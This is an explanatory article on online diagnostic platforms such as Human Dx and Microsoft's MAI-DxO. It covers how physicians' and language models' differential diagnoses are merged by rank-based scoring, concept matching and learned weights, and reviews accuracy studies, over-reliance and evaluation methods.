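# Online Diagnostic Platforms That Combine Machine Learning with Physicians' Opinions: Accuracy, Over-reliance and Evaluation

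## What online diagnostic platforms do and how their answers are judged

An online diagnostic platform is a website or phone app where a clinician describes a patient and gets back a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. The suggestions can come from other doctors, from a machine-learning model (software that learns patterns from data rather than following hand-written rules), or from both. The clinician who asked still makes the decision, so these tools are called diagnostic decision support.

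Scientific American's *Can a Crowdsourced AI Medical Diagnosis App Outperform Your Doctor?* described one such consultation in 2017. Shantanu Nundy, a physician, saw a 31-year-old patient with crippling hand pain at Mary's Center in Washington, D.C., and suspected rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. Before starting treatment, Nundy submitted the case to the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an app that collects opinions from doctors around the world. Physicians enter a question and a working diagnosis, attach any images and test results, and send the case to chosen colleagues or the whole network. Several specialists responded, and software combined their advice into a ranking of the most likely diagnoses. Nundy received the ranking within a day, and it supported the initial diagnosis.

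Smith described further steps in *Project crowdsources specialists' diagnoses for safety-net care*, written for the American Medical Association. The doctor is notified when a colleague responds and can see, step by step, how that colleague approached the case. The doctor then chooses from the merged list and later reports the outcome, after which other users can practise on the solved case.

Nundy's case gives a somewhat too favorable picture of the system. Nundy directed Human Dx's nonprofit arm, the crowd agreed with what the doctor already thought, and the account ends with the ranking, before any treatment. Agreement among colleagues is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm a diagnosis the way a test result can.

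### Crowds, models and mixtures

Human Dx in 2017 offered crowd consultation: many clinicians look at one case online, each answers independently, and software merges the answers into a single ranked list, the collective differential. A diagnosis rises on that list by appearing on many doctors' lists and near the top of them. (CrowdMed, a similar service, takes cases from patients themselves.)

The obvious users of these platforms are general practitioners who cannot reach a specialist. Around 30 million uninsured Americans depend on safety-net clinics, which treat people whether or not they can pay. According to Human Dx's grant proposal to the MacArthur Foundation, 91 percent of those clinics lack fast, reliable specialist care for the uninsured. Studies cited by Scientific American suggest that doctors could replace 25 to 30 percent of specialist visits by consulting each other online.

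The other motive is to reduce diagnostic error. *Comparison of Diagnostic Recommendations from Individual Physicians versus the Collective Intelligence* (Khoong, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that about 5 percent of American adults who seek outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. Such errors are a reason to get second opinions, but getting one from a crowd of volunteers is slow. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, can read a case description and write a list of diagnoses at any hour. In this arrangement, one clinician consults one LLM and weighs its list against their own.

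Some of these systems imitate a group of experts. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2026, simulates a panel of clinical experts. All five members of the panel are the same underlying model in different roles. One proposes diagnoses, one picks tests, and one argues against whatever the others favour, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

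Mixtures add models to a crowd of real doctors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five LLMs the same cases that Human Dx users had solved and merged the models' lists of diagnoses with the doctors'. Combining them can help because people and models miss different things. The LLMs agreed with one another more often than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a physician who does worse than a model on average can still supply the answer it lacks. For the same reason, a panel whose members are all played by one model should gain less from its size than a panel of separate people, though the member assigned to be sceptical may catch some errors.

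### What became of Human Dx

Jay Komarneni and Irving Lin founded Human Dx, which went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in the summer of 2012, as Y Combinator's *Human Dx* records. By 2017 the American Medical Association and other large professional bodies were backing it. Komarneni told Scientific American that within five years the service would be available to all 1,300 safety-net health centers and free clinics in the United States. In its proposal for a $100 million grant, Human Dx planned to reach 8,000 clinics, 50,000 specialists and more than three million patients. The proposal put the number of safety-net clinics in the country at over 10,000, perhaps because this figure included individual sites rather than organisations. Human Dx got as far as the last eight of nearly 1,900 applicants for the grant.

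Two academic physicians who knew the project, Ateev Mehrotra of Harvard and Sanjay Desai of Johns Hopkins, doubted at the time that enough doctors would keep volunteering. The service also needed specialists for cases that generalists could not solve.

Membership grew from about 5,000 contributors in Smith's account to more than 14,000 users in December 2018 (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019, *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*). But many of these people came to practise on teaching cases. Among the 2,069 users whose answers Barnett and colleagues analysed, about 59 percent were residents or fellows and 20 percent were medical students. Only 74 were subspecialists in internal medicine, such as cardiologists.

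Use with real patients appears much more limited. *Impact of digitally acquired peer diagnostic input on diagnostic confidence* (Khoong, Fontil and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 trial of the platform with 28 primary care clinicians, 22 of them in a safety-net system. The typical clinician saw the crowd's opinion 11 or 12 days after the visit, whereas an earlier project description from UCSF, the university that ran the trial, had given 12 to 24 hours. Some of the delay occurred because clinicians were slow to finish their notes and open the results.

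The Human Dx nonprofit's revenue also fell 55 percent in 2019, to $446,092, and its expenses fell 72 percent, to $425,569, according to Siviq, a site with data from nonprofits' tax returns. These sums are far too small for an organisation that had won $100 million, though they leave out Human Dx's separate company. There seems to be no public count of the clinics that joined, so the 1,300 target can't be checked directly, but on this evidence Human Dx probably missed it by a wide margin.

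Human Dx stayed open and became the medical partner of HACID, a research project that ran from September 2022 to February 2026 with €1.9 million of European Union money, according to CORDIS's *Hybrid Human Artificial Collective Intelligence in Open-Ended Decision Making*. The study by Zöller and colleagues used the platform's cases, and three of its authors worked at Human Dx. The app originally relied on a crowd of people and later added AI. Its listing in Apple's store once carried the slogan "Train your clinical reasoning", and after a version 9 update, AI and experts jointly answered users' questions. In March 2026 the store still offered Human Dx, free, as a system that combines models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Perplexity with its members' expertise. The listing does not show whether any clinic relies on the app.

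### Marking a list of diagnoses

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases with an answer fixed in advance. On Human Dx, the author of a case states the diagnosis, and an editorial board of licensed professionals vets it before anyone tries to solve the case. Researchers then mark responses right or wrong against that diagnosis, which is called the reference standard.

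Marking answers still takes judgement. Barnett and colleagues give an example where two people could reasonably disagree: a case's author wrote "parathyroid adenoma", a benign tumour of a gland in the neck, and a user answered "hyperparathyroidism", the overactivity that such a tumour causes. When two of them marked the same test cases, their agreement was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

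Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries on the list. Barnett and colleagues merged the answers of nine users per case and found the correct diagnosis in first place in 70.3 percent of cases, in the first three places in 85.6 percent and in the first five in 89.6 percent. All three figures score the same answers. Which k matters depends on how the list is used. If it only reminds a doctor of possibilities, it may be enough for the correct diagnosis to be somewhere on it, as Zöller and colleagues point out. But if a hurried doctor will act on the first entry, top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure.

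Zöller and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit for near misses. Each case scores 1/r, where r is the position of the correct diagnosis, or zero if the diagnosis is not in the top five. The measure is the average over all C cases:

MRR = (1/C) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_C)

If a platform is tested on three cases and ranks the right answer first in one, third in another and nowhere in the last, its top-1 accuracy is 33 percent, its top-3 accuracy is 67 percent, and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44.

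Longer lists have an advantage in top-k scoring whenever k is above 1. A Human Dx user may enter a single diagnosis, while Zöller and colleagues asked every LLM for five, so a top-5 score gives the LLM four more chances to be right. List length does not fully explain why groups beat individuals in Barnett and colleagues' data, because groups still did better when each person could contribute only one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted. The advantage of longer lists is still a good reason to look at the top-1 figure whenever a study gives one.

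### Why a score does not travel

Doctors' accuracy depends heavily on the cases they are tested on. In an earlier study on Human Dx, Mehrotra and Nundy compared physicians with symptom checkers and found that the physicians were wrong about 15 percent of the time. In Zöller and colleagues' much larger set of cases from the same platform, individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists 49 percent of the time. In Microsoft's test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians who could look things up were right about 36 percent of the time, against about 83 percent for MAI-DxO. MAI-DxO's score is meaningful only in comparison with the physicians' score, and neither predicts accuracy in a clinic where most people have ordinary complaints.

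Vignettes also leave out part of a doctor's work. Human Dx's editors confirm that each vignette contains enough information to support its diagnosis. Doctors have no such guarantee with patients, and much of their skill lies in deciding what to ask and which tests to order. The editors may also favour instructive cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gains they measured as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

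With real referrals, often nobody knows the diagnosis yet, so answers need a different reference standard. Khoong, Nouri and colleagues judged suggested next steps instead of diagnoses. They used electronic consultations, which are written requests from primary care clinicians that a specialist answers without seeing the patient, and counted a step as correct if two specialists had both recommended it. They could keep 35 of 52 candidate cases. In neurology, the two specialists had no recommendation in common in 9 of 19 cases. A score against this standard therefore measures agreement with specialists, and only on cases where the specialists agree with each other. The trial by Khoong, Fontil and colleagues measured how confident clinicians felt, but confidence can rise without clinicians being right more often.

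None of these is a patient outcome, such as recovery, treatment failure, hospital admission or death. A good list of diagnoses leads to a good outcome only if it arrives in time, the doctor believes the right entry, and the patient can get a treatment that works. A tool could raise top-5 accuracy by twenty percentage points without changing any outcomes if doctors would have found the same diagnoses a day later, or if the treatment would have been the same either way. It could also do harm if wrong entries on its list lead to needless scans or drugs.

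### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Whether the doctor believes the right entry is the step researchers can most easily study by experiment. The advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or reject it, which gives four combinations.

| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The tool helps, if the clinician's own answer was wrong | Under-reliance, if the clinician's own answer was wrong |
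| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, most costly if the clinician's first answer was right | The clinician has caught the tool's error |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, especially when one's own first answer was right. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice when one's own answer is wrong. Both terms apply equally to advice from a crowd and from a model. Nundy's consultation tested neither, because the doctor and the crowd agreed.

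Automation bias is a narrower idea than over-reliance. It is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, whereas over-reliance is a result. A doctor who accepts every suggestion unchecked has the habit even if the tool happens to be right each time and the results are excellent. A doctor can also over-rely on a tool without automation bias, by checking a wrong suggestion carefully, finding it convincing and following it.

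Overall accuracy can hide cases in which a tool leads a doctor to give up a right answer. Suppose that in 100 cases, a doctor working alone gets 70 right and a tool gets 80 right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the tool in 20, and neither in 10. A doctor who always follows the tool would score 80, and one who always knows whom to trust would score 90. Two doctors who each start at 70 could both reach 75 with the tool's help in different ways. One might accept 5 corrections and keep every right answer, while the other accepts 10 corrections but also changes 5 right answers to wrong ones. The tool made those five patients of the second doctor worse off, and a study can identify them only if it records what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

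## How separate diagnoses are combined into one list

In the published methods for Human Dx, clinicians first answer separately, and software matches their wording to shared medical concepts. Each diagnosis then earns points for its place on each clinician's list. The newest version multiplies those points by a weight based on the source's past accuracy. The software then adds up the points and sorts the diagnoses by their totals into one list.

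Separate answers matter because the first confident speaker in a meeting can sway the others, and five opinions may then be worth little more than one. *Evaluation of a Health Information Technology–Enabled Collective Intelligence Platform to Improve Diagnosis* (Fontil, Khoong and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinic trial planned so that at least five clinicians would review each case independently. A Human Dx user solving a case uncovers the findings piece by piece and can change the diagnosis along the way, but researchers merge only the final lists.

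### Points for rank

Suppose three doctors consider a patient with chest pain and breathlessness. Doctor A lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), then pneumonia, then heart attack. Doctor B lists pneumonia, then pulmonary embolism. Doctor C lists pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), then pulmonary embolism. Under the 1/rank rule, a diagnosis gets one point for first place on a doctor's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

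| Diagnosis | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.0 |
| Pneumonia | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pericarditis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Heart attack | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Pulmonary embolism comes first in the combined list, though only Doctor A ranked it first. A vote on first choices alone would have ended in a three-way tie. The rule can even put a diagnosis first that no doctor ranked first. If three doctors each ranked a different diagnosis first and all ranked pulmonary embolism second, it would score 1.5 and each of their first choices would score 1.0. Such a result is a weak basis for treatment because every doctor thought another diagnosis was more likely.

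The exact fractions matter little. Barnett and colleagues also tried 1/rank², which gives second place only a quarter of a point, and the top-3 accuracy of nine-person groups barely changed (85.8 percent against 85.6). Giving every listed diagnosis one full point did worse, with 62.3 percent top-1 accuracy against 70.3. This is probably because the diagnosis a user ranks first is much more likely to be correct than the ones below it, as Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) found in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*. Equal points ignore this difference and also favour people who write long lists, since a doctor who names five conditions gives out five full points.

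Under the 1/rank rule, how sure a doctor is still doesn't affect the points. A doctor who is nearly certain of pulmonary embolism and one who barely prefers it to pneumonia both give pulmonary embolism one point and pneumonia half a point.

### Deciding when two answers are the same

Adding up points works only if the software can match different doctors' terms for the same thing. In a study of specialist referrals, Khoong and colleagues found that the platform did not merge alternative spellings. For example, "EKG" and "ECG" both stand for electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but they could appear as two separate recommendations. The investigators removed such duplicates by hand.

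Duplicates clutter the list and split the vote. Suppose a first choice earns one point and a second choice earns half a point. One doctor puts "ECG" first, another puts "EKG" first, and a third puts a blood test first. All three put a chest X-ray second. The X-ray wins with 1.5 points, because "ECG" and "EKG" get only one point each. If the two abbreviations had been merged before scoring, the electrocardiogram would have won with two points. Deleting one abbreviation from the finished list doesn't add its points to the other.

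Kurvers and colleagues object that marking answers by hand, as Barnett and colleagues did, counts synonyms of the right answer together but counts synonyms of wrong answers separately, which gives the right answer an unfair advantage. Marking by hand also can't work in a clinic, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

Their alternative relies on SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary in which each concept has an identification number and a set of synonyms. The edition that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 360,000 concepts, over 83,000 of them disorders. The software first removes filler words from each diagnosis, converts British spellings to American and plurals to singulars, and identifies acronyms. It then looks for a SNOMED CT entry with exactly the same set of words. "Obstructive sleep apnea" and "OSA" lead to the same number, so their points go to one diagnosis. Sometimes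 the words fit two entries. "Kaposi's sarcoma", for example, is the name of both a disease and a pattern of abnormal tissue. In such cases, the software chooses the disease.

Exact matching rarely joins two different conditions by mistake, but it leaves many answers without a match. Kurvers and colleagues discarded 13.1 percent of users' diagnoses because they had no exact match, and 239 of 1,572 cases because the correct diagnosis had none. In the later study by Zöller and colleagues, exact matching worked for 84 percent of the physicians' diagnoses and 78 percent of the LLMs'. They matched the rest using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 in this study, that a language model computes for a phrase so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software assigns each remaining diagnosis to the SNOMED CT concept with the closest embedding. For example, it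 matched "Chlamydia infection", which had no exact match, to "Chlamydial infection (disorder)".

To check the embedding method, Zöller and colleagues ran it on the diagnoses that exact matching had already placed, and the two methods agreed 99.4 percent of the time. That is reassuring about the embeddings in general, but the diagnoses that exact matching could not place are harder. The embedding method assigns every one of those to some concept, even if it is badly garbled.

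Matching also can't fully solve the problem of broad and narrow answers. "Sleep apnea" has a different number from "obstructive sleep apnea", so the points from two doctors who broadly agree may be split between two entries. SNOMED CT records which concepts are broader or narrower versions of others. When Kurvers and colleagues accepted broader or narrower versions of the correct diagnosis as right answers, accuracy rose substantially at every group size. But they used these links only for marking, and still counted the broad and narrow versions separately when merging diagnoses.

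### Weighting the sources

Up to this point every source counts equally. Zöller and colleagues multiply each source's points by a weight learned from cases with known answers. All weights start at 1, and after each training case the software updates them:

new weight = old weight + s × (n − S)/n

Here s is the source's score on the case, n is the number of sources in the group, and S is the sum of all their scores. If the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a source that is right alone in a group of three gains 2/3. If two are right, each gains 1/3, and if all three are right, none gains. A source therefore gains weight for finding what the others miss, as well as for being accurate.

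Weights can change which diagnosis ranks first. Suppose an LLM joins the three doctors and lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second. The two diagnoses tie at 2.5 points each if the LLM has a weight of 1, but pneumonia wins by 3.5 to 3.0 if it has a weight of 2.

Zöller and colleagues learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the other four-fifths, and averaged the results over fifty such runs. Each LLM could have its own weight because it had answered every case. Most doctors had answered too few cases to be weighted individually (in Barnett and colleagues' data, 36 percent of users had solved only one), so all the doctors shared a single weight. A cardiologist's diagnosis therefore counted no more than a first-year resident's, even on a heart case.

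That leaves open how the platform would handle users who are consistently and badly wrong, a question Scientific American raised in 2017. Human Dx "shadow bans" some people for entering random characters or profanities. They can keep using the app, but researchers leave out their answers. This removes nonsense but keeps the answers of a careful doctor with poor judgement. Learned weights did better than equal ones in most configurations. Even with equal weights, groups that mixed doctors and LLMs generally did better than individual doctors and individual models, so a clinic with no records of past accuracy could still pool answers.

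Without such records, a group can still choose the most common diagnosis or follow its most confident or most senior member. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods in simulated groups of three to nine doctors, using stored answers from British general practitioners. In one dataset, 260 doctors had diagnosed nine written cases; in the other, 30 doctors had seen twelve patients played by actors. Choosing the most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average doctor in both datasets. Following the most confident member improved accuracy slightly on the written cases but not with the actors, while following the most senior member generally reduced it. Confidence was associated with accuracy only in the written cases, and doctors with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly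 less accurate.

### Why the errors have to differ

Pooling helps because a majority of judges can be right more often than each judge alone. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, one judge's error makes another's no more likely. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such judges, it is right about 83.7 percent of the time.

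If the three judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each judge alone. If they always give the same answer in half the cases and answer independently in the other half, the majority is right 74.2 percent of the time.

When a question has only two possible answers and independent judges are each usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If three such judges are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. This follows from Condorcet's centuries-old jury theorem, which also shows that a majority vote improves accuracy when the judges are usually right. Chen and Verghese invoke the theorem in *Planning for the Known Unknown* when they ask what a doctor could gain from the experience of thousands.

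Voting works better for diagnosis because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, so judges are less likely to agree on one. Suppose the same three judges, each right 40 percent of the time, never name the same wrong disease. Any two matching answers are then correct. When only one judge is right, all three answers differ, and a random pick is correct a third of the time. The group is therefore right 49.6 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent if their wrong answers always coincide.

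Pooling doctors' diagnoses raises accuracy in some cases and lowers it in others. Blanchard and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in one of nine written cases and five of twelve acted ones. These were mostly hard cases in which many doctors settled on the same wrong diagnosis. When the doctors had first seen a computer's list of possible diagnoses, pooling lowered accuracy in only two of the twelve acted cases.

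A crowd can also overrule the one member who is right. If the patient in the earlier example really had pericarditis, Doctor C was right and the merged list put the answer third. Doctor C would have needed a weight above 3, with the others at 1, to bring it to the top, which is impossible when all doctors have the same weight. Khoong and colleagues saw something similar in endocrinology referrals, where three individual responses put the specialists' agreed steps at the top but the crowd's list never did. Unlike a plain vote, the ranked list still shows pericarditis for the asking doctor to consider, but it doesn't show whether the doctors who agree are right or have made the same mistake.

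### A second model or another doctor

By this arithmetic, a less accurate partner can improve a group more than a more accurate one if it solves more of the cases the group misses. Suppose one LLM finds the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases. A second LLM also finds it in 70 but solves only 6 of the 30 that the first missed, so at least one of the two models is right in 76 cases. A doctor who is right in just 55 cases solves 12 of those 30, so at least one of the first model and the doctor is right in 82.

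The numbers in that example are invented, but Zöller and colleagues found the same pattern. Adding one physician improved every LLM they tested, even though most of the LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. Adding either of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, so a group seems to gain most from the kind of member it doesn't yet have.

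I would not carry this over unchanged to newer systems.

 

The five LLMs in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. If a model misses only 10 cases in 100, a doctor can correct at most those 10, while the doctor's wrong answers can push the model's right ones down the list in the other 90. The doctor's answers would therefore need less weight, and each new model would require measuring that weight again.

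Zöller and colleagues also suggest a cheaper arrangement for future research, in which the platform asks another doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or has low confidence. Disagreement seems the better trigger, because the British doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy poorly. Neither trigger would catch a mistake that a confident doctor and the models share.

### Where machine learning enters

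Two studies from around 2017, by Barnett and colleagues and by Khoong and colleagues, give Human Dx's ranking rule as 1/rank with no learned weights. Barnett and colleagues suggest that doctors could pool their diagnoses with paper and pencil. The rule is simpler than the method Scientific American reported in 2017, in which Human Dx used artificial intelligence to analyse and filter doctors' advice into a ranking.

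If the early platform used machine learning, it probably did so to process text. Fontil and colleagues mention search, autocomplete and "natural language understanding", which structured the clinicians' entries before the software merged them. This structuring cannot have been very thorough, since "EKG" and "ECG" still appeared as different answers.

| Step | Human Dx, about 2017–2018 | Kurvers and colleagues | Zöller and colleagues |
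|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Doctors and students | Doctors and students | Doctors and five LLMs |
| Matching the wording | Autocomplete and language software, with some duplicates left | Exact words in SNOMED CT | Exact words, then embeddings |
| Points | 1/rank | 1/rank | 1/rank |
| Source weights | None | None | Learned from past cases |

The 2025 system uses machine learning in three places: the LLMs that contribute diagnoses, the language model that computes the embeddings, and the weights. The weights are the simplest, a running total that anyone could check by hand. The system still produces the final ranking by adding fractions.

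## Accuracy on written cases with known answers

Three studies, all using cases from Human Dx, have measured how much a merged list improves on one person's list. In each, researchers took answers that users had already given while practising on the app, used a computer to form groups whose members never met, merged each group's lists and compared the result with the case author's diagnosis.

| Study | Cases | One person | Group | Correct diagnosis must be in the |
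|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | 1,572 | 62.5% | 85.6% (nine people) | first three |
| Kurvers and colleagues | 1,333 | 46% | 76% (ten people) | first three |
| Zöller and colleagues | 2,133 | about 51% | about 78% (five physicians) | first five |

### What a group adds to one doctor

Barnett and colleagues took the cases written between May 2014 and October 2016 that at least ten people had answered, and randomly drew ten answers to each. They used one answer to represent the individual and the other nine to form groups. Individuals were right in 62.5 percent of cases, groups of two in 75 percent, groups of five in about 80 percent and groups of nine in 85.6 percent. More than half of the gain between one person and nine came from adding the second person. This is good news for a service that depends on volunteers, because a doctor who stops at the fifth reply loses only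 about five percentage points of accuracy compared with one who waits for the ninth.

Seniority made little difference. Working alone, attending physicians, who have finished their training, scored 63.9 percent, residents and fellows 65.5 percent and medical students 55.8 percent. Groups of nine without an attending physician still reached 82.1 percent. Kurvers and colleagues found attending physicians slightly ahead when only the first diagnosis on the list counted, but that comparison used just 62 cases. One likely reason seniority mattered so little is that these are teaching cases. Residents study such material for exams, while written cases don't test much of what experience teaches, such as noticing which patient in a full waiting room looks ill.

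Groups were also more accurate than specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. Fifty-four specialists answered 166 such cases and got 66.3 percent right. Pairs of people from other fields got 77.7 percent, and groups of nine got 85.5 percent. For a clinic that can't get a cardiologist, such a group looks like an excellent substitute.

The comparison between individual specialists and groups of nine is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual doctors from other fields scored 63.9 percent, barely below the specialists. If a cardiologist has almost no advantage on a heart case, either the case doesn't test what cardiologists know or the app assigned it to the wrong specialty, a possibility Barnett and colleagues raise. A specialist could also enter a single diagnosis, whereas nine people will nearly always fill all three places on the merged list, which gives the group more chances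 to include the right one. Written cases also don't let a cardiologist listen to the heart or order an ultrasound scan, as they could in a clinic.

### Why one doctor scores 46 percent or 62 percent

Kurvers and colleagues started from the same 1,572 cases, used the same pool of doctors and students, and kept the top-3 rule, but individuals in their study scored 46 percent instead of 62.5 percent. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how answers were marked.

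In the earlier study, someone with medical training read every answer and could accept a diagnosis that meant the same thing in different words. If the case's author had listed several possible diagnoses, a match with any of them counted. The later study required an exact match, so it gave no credit for a misspelt answer, or for "sleep apnea" where the case's author had written "obstructive sleep apnea".

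The 46 percent figure is too low, because a doctor who writes "sleep apnea" has largely understood the problem. The 62.5 percent figure may be somewhat high, because the marker knew the right answer and could interpret vague replies generously.

Zöller and colleagues marked answers more generously than exact matching would. The correct diagnosis could be anywhere in the first five, the software assigned every answer to some medical concept, and in the 34 percent of cases with more than one correct diagnosis, any of them counted. They also left medical students, the least accurate group, out of the main analysis. Even so, the average physician reached only about 51 percent. The cases were a different and larger set with no images, so it is impossible to separate the effect of each change.

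The choice of cases can matter as much as the marking. In 2016 Mehrotra, Nundy and colleagues compared physicians on Human Dx with symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask patients about their symptoms and suggest causes. On 45 vignettes, the physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 84 percent of cases, and the symptom checkers did so in 51 percent. People also marked these answers by hand, so the 22-point gap between these physicians and the individuals in Barnett and colleagues' study probably reflects easier cases more than anything else. The symptom checkers of 2016 came before LLMs, so this result doesn't show how physicians compare with current models.

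Despite these differences, pooling removed more than half of the misses under both systems of marking. In Barnett and colleagues' data, misses fell from 37.5 percent for individuals to 14.4 percent for groups of nine. In the later study by Kurvers and colleagues, which removed the unfair advantage that hand marking gives the right answer, they fell from 54 percent to 24 percent for groups of ten.

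People with a stake in the platform took part in two of the three studies. Nundy, who directed Human Dx's nonprofit arm in 2017, co-wrote the 2019 paper and helped to test the marking guidelines. The paper lists Nundy's affiliation as George Washington University. Both founders of Human Dx, Komarneni and Lin, co-wrote the 2025 paper. The 2023 paper has six authors, none of whom lists Human Dx as an employer, although four later worked with its staff on the 2025 study. The authors' interests are a poor explanation for the result, since the 2023 paper found at least as large a gain with fully automatic marking. The data are harder to check because Human Dx owns them and, for the 2025 study, offers the full set only to academic researchers who want to reproduce the analysis.

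### Which cases doctors and models miss

Zöller and colleagues gave their cases to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Four of the five did better than the average physician. A merged list from all five models beat 85 percent of individual physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. Groups that mixed physicians with models did better than both the merged list and groups of physicians alone.

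The reason is that the models' and physicians' errors only partly overlap. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, usually in first place. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49 percent of cases, and the models had listed it in 31 to 51 percent of those.

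These ranges are narrow enough to work out roughly what happened in every 100 cases for the models that missed fewest and most.

| Who listed the correct diagnosis | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both physician and model | 41 | 31 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 20 |
| Only the model | 25 | 15 |
| Neither | 24 | 34 |

Although physicians were less accurate overall than the best model, a physician could still help by supplying the answer in about 10 of the 34 cases it missed. That number would be higher if physicians' errors were unrelated to the model's. Physicians were right in 51 percent of all cases but in only about 30 percent of those the best model missed, presumably because many of the same cases are hard for everyone.

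A clinic that already had five physicians' opinions would have gained rather little from adding a model of that generation, while a doctor working alone would have gained a lot. The five physicians' merged list lacked the correct diagnosis in 22 percent of cases, and the models had it in only 17 to 32 percent of those, or 4 to 7 of every 100 cases overall. For each model, the group had the correct diagnosis in more than half of the cases the model missed.

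Medical students were less accurate than physicians, but groups of students and LLMs still outperformed individual physicians and some groups of physicians. Zöller and colleagues suggest that such groups could matter most where experts are scarce.

### Models working alone on hard cases

Newer models have done far better than these five, and on harder tests. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. *Science* published the work in 2026 without the word "superhuman" in the title, according to a citation by M3 Global Research, a market research company.

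The study mixed classic training cases with the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. M3 Global Research reported that, across the reasoning tasks, the model's answers included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80 percent of the time. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of the emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

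With 76 patients, that gap amounts to about nine people. Given the small sample, the model's true score could be anywhere between roughly 56 and 78 percent, so on emergency cases the model is about as accurate as the physicians and probably more accurate. Semafor's short report doesn't mention what the physicians could look up, and Microsoft's work shows that this can change the result a great deal.

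*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft test designed to address the complaint that vignettes give away too much. The test turns 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low oxygen and shadows on his lung images. Either can then ask questions, order tests or give a single final diagnosis.

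A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. Requests must name a specific test, since "blood work" is too vague. In early trials the gatekeeper replied "not available" when the published case lacked a result, but this was a clue that the question led nowhere, so the gatekeeper now invents a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

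Another model marks the final answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same even if a detail is missing. This is arguably better than matching diagnosis names, because it ignores differences that don't affect the patient. The automatic marks agreed well with physicians' marks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on the AI system's answers and 0.87 on the doctors' answers. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the automatic mark was too strict.

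The test also adds up the bill, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test at a large American health system.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy in this table comes from o3, the underlying OpenAI model. The simulated panel of doctors added one percentage point in the cheaper setting and seven in the other. The panel's clearest benefit was cutting o3's spending by more than two thirds without losing accuracy, because one panel member objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The panel improved weaker models' accuracy more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

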